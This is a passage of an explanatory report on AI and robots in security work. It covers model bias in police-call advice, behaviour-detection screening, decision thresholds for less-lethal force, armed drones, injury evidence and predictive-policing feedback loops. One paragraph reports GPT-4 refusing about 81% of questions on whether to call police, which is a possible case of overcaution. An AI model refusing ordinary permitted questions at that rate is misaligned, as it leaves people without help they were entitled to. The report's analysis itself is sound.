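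Answers varied far more between models than within one model. Claude and GPT-4 gave different kinds of answer (yes, no or "it depends") for 76.8% of the clips, Claude and Gemini for 65.4%, and GPT-4 and Gemini for 30.4%. When the researchers repeated the police question to the same model, its answers differed for fewer than 10% of clips. The answer a homeowner received would therefore have depended more on the choice of model than on chance variation.

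The researchers never told the models where a clip came from, yet the answers varied with the neighbourhood. After allowing for the activity, the time of day and other factors, GPT-4 and Gemini recommended calling the police less often in areas with more white residents. GPT-4's rate of recommending it was about three percentage points lower where the share of white residents was 10 points higher. That estimate is based on only 257 clips, because GPT-4 refused to answer about 81% of the police questions.

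Among clips with an annotated crime, Gemini recommended the police more often in majority-white areas (64.7%) than elsewhere (51.8%). Darker skin did not significantly raise the rate of police recommendations for any of the models.

The models' wording also differed by area. Gemini's phrase "casing the property" was more typical of areas where white residents were a minority, while GPT-4 mentioned delivery workers more in majority-white areas. The frames probably showed clues to the area, such as the style of the houses. A guard who knows a street can tell a neighbour from a stranger, but software that picks up only the look of the street may treat the same visit differently depending on who lives nearby. Together, the factors that Jain and colleagues measured explained only 10% to 37% of the variation in the models' recommendations.

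### Airport officers who watched for unusual behaviour

People have tried a similar method without software. In 2007 the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport checkpoints, began deploying officers across the country to watch passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception. By 2012 about 3,000 officers were doing this at 176 airports. They compared passengers with what was normal in that setting and gave points for any of the 94 signs and related indicators they noticed. According to the TSA, an officer needed less than 30 seconds to observe an average passenger.

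The officers searched passengers who scored enough points and had a casual conversation with them. If a passenger's score rose past a second threshold, the officers called the police. The procedure resembles anomaly detection, with an officer doing the scoring.

The programme had cost about $900 million by 2013, when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, published its second review, *Aviation Security*. It drew on four earlier reviews of research, covering more than 400 studies. In those studies, people correctly judged from behaviour whether someone was lying 54% of the time, barely better than chance. One of the four reviews found that people with training in fields such as law enforcement did no better than people without it.

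Of the 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said that different officers could interpret certain behaviours differently. Officers referred between 0 and 26 passengers for a search per 160 hours of work. The airport where an officer worked explained more of this variation than any other factor GAO examined. Some variation was to be expected, because airports have different passengers.

Over two years at 49 airports, officers made about 61,000 referrals. About 8,700 of these went on to the police, who made 365 arrests, so 99.4% of referrals did not lead to an arrest. The recorded reasons for arrest included outstanding warrants, false documents and suspected drugs. As far as the records show, most of even the correct alerts did not involve a plan to attack an aircraft.

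A study by the TSA's parent department, Homeland Security, found that the officers were between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on the definition of high risk. GAO thought the comparison was unfair because officers knew which passengers they had picked at random and might have searched them less thoroughly. Passengers picked for their behaviour also began with more points, so they needed fewer extra points before an officer called the police. The department rejected GAO's recommendation to limit the funding.

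A small study of a similar programme in another country suggests that the officers may have been responding more to passengers' physical attributes than to their behaviour. Passengers picked for their behaviour were more likely to face further questioning than randomly chosen ones, but no more likely than passengers with similar physical attributes. The researchers concluded that the higher rate of questioning owed more to profiling than to the observation of behaviour.

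The TSA ended the programme in the 2017 fiscal year. According to TSA officials cited by GAO, the recommendation was one of several reasons the department supported cutting the number of these officers. The TSA reduced its list to 36 signs and cited 178 sources for them. GAO found valid evidence in three of the sources, which supported eight of the signs.

The 54% figure concerns lies, and GAO found little research on whether behaviour reveals a plan to do harm. The figure still matters for robots, because software trained to copy these officers' referrals would learn from labels with very little connection to danger. GAO found more promising results for some interview techniques, such as asking questions that a liar hasn't prepared for. It also described early work on software that combines body movement, voice and brief facial expressions, some of which people can't notice in real time.

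### Cummings's argument about unfamiliar situations

Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, thinks machine learning has a more basic weakness. She argues in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* that it lacks top-down reasoning, which means using knowledge of a situation to work out what the evidence means. A detector instead works from patterns in the pixels to a label. A guard who saw a suitcase on the pavement below the open window might guess that the woman had just come back from a trip without her keys, even if they had never come across that combination before.

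Cummings considers this weakness most serious where uncertainty grows quickly and a system must adapt to something unknown. *AI Deployment Lessons Learned* (Cummings, 2024) adds that probability estimates do not approximate judgement under uncertainty. For example, an anomaly score of 0.9 may be a poor guide to footage of a street festival, even if it is reliable on footage like the training videos. *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI* (Cummings, 2025) still lists unexpected actions by others among the problems of self-driving cars.

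Colledanchise photographed a paper printout of a fire extinguisher, and a commercial recognition service labelled it a fire extinguisher with a score of 94%. An arsonist could use such printouts to fool a patrol robot that checks safety equipment, though a guard walking past would probably notice that they were paper.

Other researchers call the same weakness brittleness. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) defines it as a system's failure to produce reasonable results just beyond the limits of its expertise. The rule-based expert systems of the 1980s were brittle, and the paper argues that systems trained on large amounts of data are too. In the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich recommends adding a process that detects novelty, so people can collect new data, retrain the system and test it again.

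Training data matter so much because they replace a written specification, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains. The rules for a door lock can list who may enter, but a network learns to spot intruders from examples, and the engineer who supplies them may not notice that none shows a resident climbing in.

The best reply to Cummings is that far fewer scenes are now unfamiliar to models. The 2018 network was trained on 1,610 videos, and its training included no information about what a relay race was. A current video-language model has been trained on far more pictures and text, and could plausibly recognise the runners and explain why a crowd had gathered. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite found about half of the anomalies in one collection with only a written instruction and no training on the task.

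This reply persuasively counters the claim that software can cope only with scenes close to a narrow set of examples. Testing a system where it will be used is still necessary, since nobody can list in advance everything a model will misread. Cummings warns that impressive demonstrations are no substitute for such testing.

Newer models can also use written information, which the 2018 network could not. For example, a residents' office could note that the tenant of flat 3 had reported losing her keys, and a model could consider that when assessing the footage. Someone would still have to write the note and check that it was true.

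A better recognition model cannot recover information that the footage doesn't contain. Suppose robots film 100 people climbing through windows, 70 of them residents and 30 burglars, and the footage of all 100 looks alike. The most accurate model using only the footage would call everyone a resident, which would be right 70 times and miss every burglar.

Now suppose the robots can check a list that correctly identifies 60 of the residents and never clears a burglar. If they treated the other 40 people as burglars, they would be right 30 times. That would make 90 correct decisions out of 100, without the software being any better at interpreting video. The ten mistakes would be residents missing from the list, who might find police waiting at their windows. A guard could probably clear most of those ten by asking all 40 people which flat they lived in and then ringing a neighbour's bell.

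## Robots with less-lethal weapons

The ten residents missing from the list would have to explain themselves to the police, but nobody would have hurt them. If the robot at the window carried pepper spray and used it on everyone it couldn't clear, the same ten mistakes would leave ten people half-blinded outside their own homes. The software would be just as accurate, but evidence good enough to justify calling the police might not be good enough to justify using the spray.

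### How a weapon changes the decision rule

Decision theory offers a simple rule for how much evidence an action needs. Let p be the probability that the threat is real. Let C_FP be the cost of acting against someone harmless (a false positive), and C_FN the cost of failing to act against someone dangerous (a false negative). Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, while not acting has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is the better choice when the first figure is lower, which works out as:

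act only if p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose a missed threat does 99 units of harm and bothering a guard with a false alert does 1. An alert is then worth sending if the chance of a real threat is above 1 ÷ 100, or 1%. The imaginary weapon detector whose alerts were right 1.9% of the time would meet that threshold. If the robot instead fires something at the person, and doing so wrongly does 99 units of harm, the threshold rises to 99 ÷ 198, or 50%, and the same detector would fall far below it. These values are invented, as are the others in the table, which keeps the harm of a missed threat at 99.

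| Action | Cost of doing it to someone harmless | Lowest probability that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Send a guard a picture | 1 | 1% |
| Give a spoken warning | 5 | 5% |
| Block the person's way with lights and a siren | 20 | 17% |
| Fire a less-lethal weapon | 99 | 50% |
| Fire a gun | 891 | 90% |

A mistake with a less-lethal weapon does less harm than a mistake with a gun. This is the main argument for such weapons, but it also means that people who follow the rule will use them on weaker evidence. If 100 people each have a 60% chance of being dangerous, then under the rule someone with only a gun should shoot none of them, but someone with a less-lethal weapon should fire at all 100, including about 40 who are harmless. Given the harms assumed here, firing is still better than doing nothing because it stops about 60 real threats, but it could easily be worse than asking a question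 first.

The rule assumes that the weapon prevents all of the harm. If it prevents only a share e, the probability threshold for using it becomes C_FP ÷ (C_FP + e × C_FN). When C_FP and C_FN are equal, a less-lethal weapon that prevents half the harm raises the threshold from 50% to 67%.

The rule also compares acting now with never acting, although a robot can often wait for better evidence. Holding back carries less risk if officers are about to arrive, because they may still stop the threat.

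A security firm will probably be blamed if its robot misses an attacker, while a harmless passer-by suffers if the robot sprays the wrong person, so the firm has a reason to set the threshold for using pepper spray too low. The law also requires force to be necessary and proportionate, so it isn't enough for spraying to have a lower expected harm than not spraying.

### Tear gas, a turret and the Dallas robot

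Police and soldiers have already used drones to drop tear gas on crowds. Israeli forces did this to protesters at the Gaza border in 2018, and police in the Indian state of Haryana did it to protesting farmers in February 2024. People flew these drones and decided when to release the gas.

Gas makes the decision rule harder to apply because it affects everyone nearby. If ten people in a crowd of 200 are throwing stones, an operator can be certain about all ten and still gas the other 190. The harm of acting wrongly then has to include the harm to those 190, however accurate the identification was.

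In September 2022, the newspaper Haaretz reported that the Israeli army had installed a remotely operated crowd-control turret above a checkpoint in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank. Such turrets can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Software helps track a target, but according to the maker, Smart Shooter, a person selects the target and the munition. Better tracking could prevent a shot from hitting the wrong person, but it doesn't help the soldier decide whether the intended target is a threat.

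Dallas police set the precedent for lethal use of a robot in 2016, when they killed a gunman with a bomb-disposal robot. He had already shot five officers, so the police had little need for software to establish that he was dangerous. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether they had to kill him, and the case offers little guidance for situations where a robot encounters someone whose intentions are unclear.

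### Axon's Taser drone

Axon, the American company that makes the Taser, announced in June 2022 that it was developing a drone to shock mass shooters. The announcement came less than ten days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a primary school in Uvalde, Texas, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, argued that another person with a gun was then the only workable response to a mass shooter.

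The drone would have carried a loudspeaker for giving orders as well as the Taser. If the shock failed, it could have rammed the attacker, according to Fortune (2022). In a statement quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Axon to halt taser drone project after ethics board resigns in protest* (2022), Smith described the system as "remotely operated", so a person would have decided when to fire. The project was at an early stage. Axon had produced computer images of a design and tested internally whether a flying drone could fire Taser darts, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*.

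Axon's ethics board of outside experts had reviewed an earlier, narrower idea for a police drone with a Taser, but heard about the school version only days before the announcement. Its members pleaded with the company to pull back, and many thought the company was "trading on the tragedy" of Uvalde and another recent shooting, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). Smith replied that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety and could save lives.

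By 6 June, Axon had halted the project and nine members of the board had resigned. The board had 12 members according to Fortune, or 13 according to Henriquez (2022), in *Axon Ethics Board members resign after company announces plans*. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the nine objected to both the weapon and the plan to place drones in advance at possible targets and surround those places with cameras streaming live video. A school would have had these cameras every day, whether or not anyone fired the Taser.

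The idea of shocking people from the air persists. The Markup reported that Axon had bought a military drone maker by September 2023. A 2025 medical study of Axon's newest Taser cites use from drones as a reason to test longer shocks.

### Drones for school shootings

Another American company, which reports call Campus Guardian Angel or Mithril Defense, has gone further than Axon by keeping small drones in boxes inside schools for use against an attacker. People fly the drones from the company's headquarters in Austin, Texas, and its chief executive says artificial intelligence does not operate them.

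A response starts when someone at the school sees a weapon and presses a panic button, according to Straight Arrow's *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings*. One member of the remote team follows the person with the gun, and another picks the best views from the school's cameras. A commander, usually with hostage-rescue experience, leads the team. Four others talk to police, teachers and whoever raised the alarm. The company aims to respond within five seconds, reach the attacker within 15 and incapacitate them within 60.

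If a child is walking along a corridor with a gun, the pilots use the drone's two-way radio to try to talk the child into putting it down. If someone is already shooting people, they immediately ram the attacker with the drone or use pepper gel, the company told Geo News (*Drones to fight school shooters?*, 2026). This is roughly what the decision rule recommends, since visible shooting is much stronger evidence of a threat and makes waiting far more harmful.

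Reports differ on whether the drones fire projectiles. According to Geo News, they do not. Hartman (2026), in *Photos*, an account of a demonstration at a Texas high school, reports that the drones can shoot "powdered bullets" and knock a punching dummy to the ground.

Roebuck (2026) reports in *Could drones stop a school shooter?* that the company asks police for permission to use force but won't wait for it in an emergency. The human in the loop is then a private contractor watching a video feed, and the school's own police may not have approved the force.

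Most presses of the panic button would probably be mistakes. The United States has roughly 130,000 schools, and Geo News cites a count of 233 firearm incidents at American schools in 2025. Suppose every school had the drones, every incident led to one press, and each school also had one mistaken press every ten years, a rate invented for illustration. There would then be 13,000 mistaken presses a year, and only about 1.8% of all presses would involve a real incident.

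A 1.8% chance of a real attacker is more than enough to justify sending a drone to look. Reaching the 50% threshold for using force would take evidence that is about 56 times as likely with a real attacker as without one. A clear view of someone firing at people would be enough, but a glimpse of a teenager holding something long and dark would not, because the object could be harmless, like the clarinet that led a school to lock down.

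The pilots also have to avoid attacking the wrong armed person. Many American schools have a police officer, who would probably run towards the shots with a gun drawn and could look like the shooter on a drone's camera. One pilot is assigned to find that officer. This is sensible, but it wouldn't cover an off-duty officer or an armed parent whom nobody in Austin knew about.

As of October 2026, nobody had used the drones in a real shooting. Deltona High School in Florida was the first school to adopt them, Roebuck reported. In July, CBS News listed schools in Colorado, Florida and Georgia that would have the drones for the new academic year (*Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters*). The company charges about $8 per student per month, according to Hartman, or roughly $96,000 a year for a school of 1,000 students. Two Texas districts that planned to install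 the drones were waiting for the money.

Chris Curran, who studies education policy at the University of Florida, told Straight Arrow that a drone could spare an officer from being the first to enter a room with a gunman. Kenneth Trump, a school security consultant, warned of "so many variables" and a high risk of unintended consequences. The company's demonstrations can show that a skilled pilot flies fast enough to reach an actor in a corridor, but they can't settle this disagreement because everyone taking part knows there is an attacker.

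A second American company, Brecourt Solutions, is developing a human-piloted indoor drone that would disable a shooter's gun instead of the shooter, according to Centrum.cz's *Dron, který dokáže zneškodnit střelce?*. The company says its tests have made several types of firearm malfunction, but it has published no independent check. If the device worked, a mistake would do much less harm than a Taser shock, because a drone that touched a clarinet mistaken for a gun would leave the student holding it uninjured. The drone would still have to hit a small, moving gun while someone was firing it.

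### A virtual-reality test of robots against a shooter

McClurg and Wagner (2025), in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, tested whether a robot could slow an attacker down. They imagined that a robot already working in a school, for example as a cleaner, could do this in an emergency. They recruited 150 men from a university, with an average age of 23.5. Each man played a school shooter for five minutes in a virtual copy of Columbine High School, the site of a 1999 massacre, and tried to shoot as many computer-controlled people as he could.

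The virtual school had one robot on each floor, which moved slightly faster than the participant walked. In the "aggressive" version, the robot raced to where software predicted the shooter would be five seconds later. In the "passive" version, it followed him from five metres away. Some robots used flashing lights and a siren, and some also released puffs of smoke. Each group had 30 participants.

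| Robot's approach | Distraction | Average number of victims |
|---|---|---|
| No robot | None | 35.2 |
| Aggressive | The robot's presence only | 32.1 |
| Aggressive | Lights and siren | 29.2 |
| Aggressive | Lights, siren and smoke | 18.8 |
| Passive | Lights, siren and smoke | 24.8 |

The aggressive robot with lights, siren and smoke reduced the number of victims by 46.6% compared with no robot. Smoke made the biggest difference. Adding lights and a siren to an aggressive robot cut the number of victims by about 9%, which could easily be chance, while adding smoke cut it by a further 36%. The aggressive robot did better than the passive one with the same equipment, but that difference was not statistically significant either. Across all versions, robots reduced the number of victims by about a quarter, a result that narrowly missed significance once McClurg and Wagner corrected for the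 number of hypotheses they tested.

The comparison with the no-robot group may be flawed. The paper describes this group in one place as part of the study and in another as coming from an earlier study. If it came from the earlier study, the researchers didn't assign people to it at random, and some of the 46.6% could reflect differences between the two groups of volunteers. The evidence for the effect of smoke is stronger, because the effect also appears in the comparison between robots.

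Participants can't die in virtual reality, and they had no time to learn to ignore the robot or destroy it. Somewhat reassuringly, an earlier study by the same researchers found that role-players matched real school shooters on shots fired, accuracy and number of victims. The people in the virtual school followed simple rules for running and hiding, and McClurg and Wagner leave the effect of smoke on evacuation to later work. If smoke slows people down, the robot could save fewer lives than the study suggests.

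The simulation always gave the robot the shooter's identity and position. McClurg and Wagner assumed that the school's cameras would supply the position, so the study tested neither identification nor judgement. No participant played a police officer, a student with a replica gun or a caretaker with a drill, and the robot never had to decide whether to intervene.

The result can still inform the decision rule. If a robot prevents 46.6% of the harm, and a missed attack and a mistaken response each have a harm score of 99, the probability of an attack needed to justify acting rises from 50% to about 68%. But filling a corridor with smoke by mistake would usually do less harm than shocking a student. If that mistake had a score of 20, the required probability would be about 30%. A robot that gets in the way could therefore reasonably act on weaker evidence than one that fires a Taser, even though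 it stops fewer attacks than a perfect weapon would.

### What the weapons do to people

The harm from a wrongful use depends partly on how badly the weapon injures people. The most worrying figures are for rubber and plastic bullets, beanbag rounds and similar projectiles. *Death, injury and disability from kinetic impact projectiles in crowd-control settings* (Haar and colleagues, 2017) reviews 26 articles describing injuries to 1,984 people, of whom 53 died and 300 were permanently disabled. Blows to the head and neck caused about half of the deaths and 83% of the permanent disabilities.

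About 2.7% of the people in those articles died, but that doesn't mean 2.7% of people hit by a rubber bullet die. Doctors are more likely to write about a lost eye than a bruise, and no one counted the shots that missed or the people who never went to hospital. CCLA (2022), from a Canadian civil liberties group, cautions that such findings "do not enable estimates of prevalence". Some injuries could also be more common than the articles suggest. *Risks and regulation of rubber scattershot in Switzerland* (2024) describes a long series of eye injuries from rubber shot and warns of underreporting.

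Tear gas and pepper spray appear less dangerous. *Health impacts of chemical irritants used for crowd control* (2017) covered 5,131 injured people, of whom two (about 0.04%) died and 58 (about 1.1%) had permanent disabilities. About three quarters of the injuries were minor. The containers can cause more severe injuries than the chemicals. Of 231 injuries from canisters and other projectiles, 27% were severe, including head injuries and vision loss. A canister falling from a drone could plausibly cause the same kind of injury.

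Figures are better for the weapons that officers use at close range, because police forces record each use. *Injury rates following conducted electrical weapons and other less-lethal force modalities* (Nielsen, Munkholm and colleagues, 2025) combines 19 studies of real police encounters. The table gives the share of uses after which the person had an injury, averaged so that larger studies count for more.

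| Type of force | All studies | Higher-quality studies |
|---|---|---|
| Pepper spray | 20.2% | 6.0% |
| Taser or similar | 24.5% | 26.8% |
| Baton | 30.4% | 40.7% |
| Police dog | 43.4% | 95.7% |
| Physical force | 59.4% | 31.4% |

The ranking depends on which studies are included, and the 95.7% for dogs comes from a single study. Individual studies of Tasers reported injury rates from 0% to 75.6%, partly because some researchers may have counted the small punctures from the darts while others did not. Officers also choose different weapons for different people, so a weapon they save for violent suspects will look more harmful than it is. Nielsen and colleagues call the evidence weak. It is probably enough to conclude that pepper spray injures people less often than batons do, but not to rank the weapons precisely.

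Most Taser injuries in these studies were mild. Serious injuries were rare but included head injuries, which can happen when someone loses muscle control and falls. In one study, police forces had 6.4 times as many sudden deaths in custody in the first year after introducing Tasers as before. This doesn't prove that Tasers caused the deaths, but it is a reason not to assume that they cause only minor injuries.

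Experiments have found little danger from the electricity itself. Baliatsas, Gerbecks and colleagues (2021), in *Human Health Risks of Conducted Electrical Weapon Exposure*, reviewed 33 experiments and judged the risk low, especially for shocks of 5 to 15 seconds, although 22 had a higher risk of bias. Most volunteers in such experiments are healthy adults in a safe room, and someone who has taken cocaine and is fighting with police on a staircase may react differently.

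#### Which of these risks a robot would change

A Taser shock normally lasts five seconds, which gives an officer time to take hold of the person. A drone can't handcuff anyone, so its operator may have to keep the shock going until officers arrive. For *Electrical effect on probe wounds after long time exposure* (2025), Kunz, Ho and colleagues therefore gave 14 volunteers shocks of 20 to 30 seconds. They found small puncture wounds but no burns.

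The result is mildly reassuring about effects on the skin, but not about much else. The volunteers came from an Axon training course and knew the shock was coming, and the researchers placed the darts by hand on the lower body. The study didn't examine effects on the heart, injuries from falling, or darts fired from a moving drone at a moving person. Thirty seconds might also be too short for the nearest officer to arrive from the other side of a large school.

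Haar and colleagues found that the severity of projectile injuries varied with the part of the body hit, the firing distance and how soon the person got medical care. A robot could have an advantage in the first two because it can hold its position under fire while it takes aim, and its software could block shots at someone's head or from too close. Nobody has published injury figures from real use that test this. A robot is more likely to be at a disadvantage in medical care, since a remote pilot in Austin can't rinse a student's eyes or check that someone is still breathing.

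The effects of ramming are even less well understood, because none of these reviews covers people hit by drones. Geo News reports that the school drones weigh about two pounds, and CBS News gives their top speed as 50 miles per hour. At that speed, a drone would have about 225 joules of energy, well over one and a half times that of a cricket ball from a very fast bowler. The drone is broader, which would spread the force, but a blow to the face could still be serious. If the drone hit the school's police officer by mistake, it might also leave the children without the one person already there to protect them.

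### Whether carrying a Taser leads to more force

A weapon can change an encounter even if nobody fires it. In *The “Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect”*, Ariel, Lawes and colleagues (2019) studied this in a randomised trial with the City of London Police, which covers the capital's financial district. According to the University of Cambridge, they assigned a Taser-carrying officer to 400 frontline shifts between June 2016 and June 2017 and compared these with 400 shifts without Tasers. Officers dealt with 5,981 incidents over the year.

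Officers carrying Tasers used force 48% more often than officers on the Taser-free shifts, and colleagues who worked alongside them without a Taser used it 19% more often. Force included handcuffing, restraint and irritant spray. Officers drew their Tasers only nine times and shocked people twice, so using the Taser accounts for very little of the increase.

Ariel and colleagues attribute the result to the "weapons effect", the idea that the sight of a weapon makes people more aggressive. On this account, suspects saw the Taser and became hostile, and officers responded with force. Complaints did not rise (five on Taser shifts and nine on the others), which the researchers take as a sign that the police weren't starting the confrontations.

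The evidence on suspects is thinner than that on officers. Suspects assaulted police six times on Taser shifts and three times on the others. Ariel and colleagues consider this doubling important, but if assaults were equally likely on both kinds of shift, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about half the time. Officers with a Taser might also have felt safer entering confrontations they would otherwise have avoided by talking. Random allocation makes it likely that carrying the Taser caused the extra force, but the trial can't establish whether suspects or officers changed their behaviour first.

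Police can use force more often without causing more injuries. In three of four comparisons that Nielsen and colleagues review, suspects' injuries were 30% to 78% lower after police introduced Tasers, or in forces that had them. Both findings could be right if officers used force more often but did less damage each time. A buyer of armed robots would need to measure both the number of uses and the injuries per use, because the injury rate per use could be low even if the number of uses had risen sharply.

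The London result may not apply to robots. Someone who reacts angrily to a visible Taser might react just as angrily to one on a robot, or might fear the robot more, or find it ridiculous. An operator in another building is in no physical danger, so they don't need to use force in self-defence. That could make the operator more patient, but it also removes one reason to avoid a confrontation.

The 19% rise among officers without Tasers suggests that studies of armed robots should also count the force used by the people working alongside them. If guards who patrol with an armed robot become readier to grab people, this will not appear in the robot's log. A police force could test for this effect by randomly choosing the shifts on which its robots carry weapons and recording all the force that officers use on every shift.

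Ariel and colleagues suggest keeping Tasers out of sight. The school drones already meet that condition, since they stay in their boxes until someone raises an alarm. An armed patrol robot would be harder to hide, and it would display its weapon all day to people walking to their cars.

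## Systems that change with experience

A trial comparing a robot's armed and unarmed shifts would take months, and the robot's software might change in that time. The maker can replace its neural network, staff can change its settings, and an adaptive system changes by itself as it collects new data. Any of these changes can make the robot more useful, and can also affect how often it makes mistakes.

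### What can change after a robot arrives

Anomaly-detection software can use new footage to update its model of what is normal at a site. If a baker starts arriving at 4 a.m., the software might raise an alert every morning for a week and then stop, sparing the guards some false alarms. Security Management's *From Guards to Guardians*, a trade-magazine article, claims that AI can "continuously refine" its baselines in this way. It names no product that does so, and one of its two authors is a vice president at the security company Allied Universal. A manager could approve each revision, but a system that revises its baseline every night will probably do so without approval.

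Firms can use guards' responses to adjust the alert threshold. If guards have dismissed every knife alert that scored below 0.6, raising the threshold to 0.6 would save them work, at the risk of missing a real knife. Security Management expects firms to create a job for adjusting alert settings and supporting retraining, so a person would approve the change. Software could also raise the threshold automatically after a set number of dismissals.

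A patrol route can change in response to past incidents or blocked paths, so that the robot spends more time where trouble is likely and less time stuck. A site manager might approve a new route each month, or scheduling software might pick one each night. Knightscope's robots already drive towards a place where another sensor has detected something, but that is a response to a single event, and it counts as learning only if the event also changes where the robot patrols later.

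The underlying neural network usually changes when the vendor sends an update. Knightscope's *How Does a #SecurityRobot See?* (2019) describes how the company labelled more than a million images and trained its software repeatedly until it was accurate enough for a client's site. The vendor decides when an update is good enough, and customers may notice only that their alerts have changed. An update can improve or worsen detection at every site at once.

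### Which robots learn on site

The best-documented guard robot that learned on site was a research machine that patrolled an office of the security company G4S in Tewkesbury, England (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, *The STRANDS Project*, 2016). During its 2015 deployment it recorded 42,850 walking paths. Each night its software sorted some of that day's paths into groups of similar movements, such as approaching a desk. If someone's path the next day was very different from every group, the robot approached them and asked them to confirm their identity with a card reader.

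The robot also learned its routes by logging how long each stretch took and whether it got through. It then favoured stretches that had been quick and reliable at the same time of day. Hawes and colleagues do not describe a person approving the new movement groups or routes.

Evidence that commercial robots learn like this is much weaker, and the wording of announcements can mislead. Automated Warehouse's *NYPD deploys Knightscope security robot in Manhattan subway* reported that the Times Square robot would spend its first two weeks "training and learning protocols". Smart Cities Connect described the same two weeks as "training, configuration, and setup protocols", which sounds more like staff preparing a machine. According to the NYPD policy that covered it, *Situational Awareness Cameras* (2023), the robot followed a pre-programmed route and used video analytics only to avoid obstacles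 and warn of dangerous heat. A robot set up like that wasn't learning what normal behaviour looks like in a subway station.

An earlier draft of the policy stated that the devices did not use artificial intelligence or machine learning. The NYPD removed the statement after a commenter pointed out that the industry has no standard definitions of those terms. The objection was fair, but replacing the statement with a plain account of what the software could change would have informed the public better than deleting it.

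The department's tactical robots, including its Spot, have even less opportunity to learn from experience. Officers steer them by hand, and the department keeps none of their video, sound or sensor data, according to the NYPD's *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026). If officers follow that policy, footage from a hostage scene can't become training data.

Knightscope advertises "dynamic routing" and software that closes routine alerts, but it doesn't claim on its sales page that a robot learns from the site it patrols. Customers' sites sometimes supply training data, as when the Pennsylvania school agreed to help train its weapon detector. On this evidence, a guard robot in use today is more likely to change through a vendor's update or a new setting than by learning from its own patrols. A buyer told that a robot is "learning" should ask which part of the software changes, what data change it,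 and whether anyone has to approve the result.

### Feedback loops

Suppose two districts, north and south, have equal crime, but the police have 60 past records from the north and 40 from the south. A robot always patrols the district with more records and logs one incident per patrol. After 50 patrols, the north has 110 records and the south still has 40, so the north's share has risen from 60% to 73% even though crime is still equal. After another 50 patrols, it would be 80%.

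All of those records could be accurate. The robot would have found just as many incidents in the south, but it never went there. If it had divided its 50 patrols evenly, the records would be 85 for the north and 65 for the south, and the north's share would have fallen to 57%.

The starting gap could come from years of heavier policing. It could also come from something as small as a brief rise in crime or one bad prediction, both of which *FairSense* (2025) lists as possible triggers. In *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?*, Asaro (2016) expected police robots to follow this pattern. He argued that police would probably send more of them to poor and minority neighbourhoods, where the robots would lead to more arrests and so to more data that could justify sending robots there.

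Most research on the problem concerns software used to decide where human officers patrol. The best-known program, PredPol, adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks, in which each crime temporarily raises the predicted risk of another nearby. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats the objection that seismographs are everywhere and record an earthquake wherever it happens, whereas officers can discover crimes to record only where they patrol.

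#### Why the records don't correct themselves

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled the problem as an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a past record, and its colour shows the district. Every day someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends an officer to the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime, a new ball of the same colour goes into the urn. With 60 balls for the north and 40 for the south, the officer would at first go north 60% of the time, instead of always.

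If the districts have equal crime, the north's share settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the starting records. With starting records of 60 and 40, that share would average 60% and fall between about 50% and 70% in 95% of cases. On average, choosing at random therefore neither widens nor closes the gap.

The result is more extreme when crime rates differ. If an officer has a 10% chance of discovering a crime on each visit to one district and an 11% chance in the other, splitting patrols in proportion to these rates would send about 52% of them to the second district. In the model, the second district eventually gets all of them, but this can take a very long time. If each district starts with 50 records, it would typically take more than a trillion patrols across both districts for the second to reach even a 90% share. With a gap this small, the result is a warning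 about the direction of the error rather than a forecast for a real police force.

The loop works much faster if old records fade, as they do in PredPol. Ensign and colleagues simulated this for the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most past drug incidents, giving each record a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Based on estimated drug use, the busier area should have received 56.7% of patrols. When the simulation used only crimes that officers discovered, it moved towards sending all patrols there within 1,000 days. Adding residents' reports, which don't depend on where officers patrol, reduced the error but didn't remove it.

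#### Discarding some of the records

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that discards a larger share of the incidents from places officers visit more often. If 60% of patrols go north, the software ignores a random 60% of the incidents officers discover there, and 40% of those they discover in the south. Suppose the robot made 30 patrols in the north and 20 in the south, again logging one incident each time. The software would keep 12 new records from each district, bringing the totals to 72 and 52. The north's share would fall to 58%, and it would keep moving towards 50% as patrols continued.

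In the simulations, this correction brought PredPol's predictions close to the right split, though they still varied a good deal. It would not help the robot that always goes north, because that robot has no new records from the south to keep. Some patrols therefore have to go where the software expects to find little. A STRANDS robot that offered information on a touchscreen in an Austrian care home did something similar. It visited places where people often used the screen, but also places where use was uncertain. Use of the screen rose, although the study had no comparison group.

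The correction also assumes that discovered and reported incidents match the true crime rates. Residents of some areas report a smaller share of crimes to the police, and discarding records can't add crimes that were never reported. In a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, software trained on victims' reports predicted too few hotspots in such areas.

#### Later results from Baltimore

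Feedback loops don't necessarily make predictive software worse than the method it replaces. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol with hot-spot policing, a simpler method that sends officers where crime has recently been densest. The study simulated 300 days in Baltimore under eight combinations of officer numbers, crime types and reporting. On average, PredPol caught the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight, and in five it had the smallest gap in police numbers between Black and white neighbourhoods.

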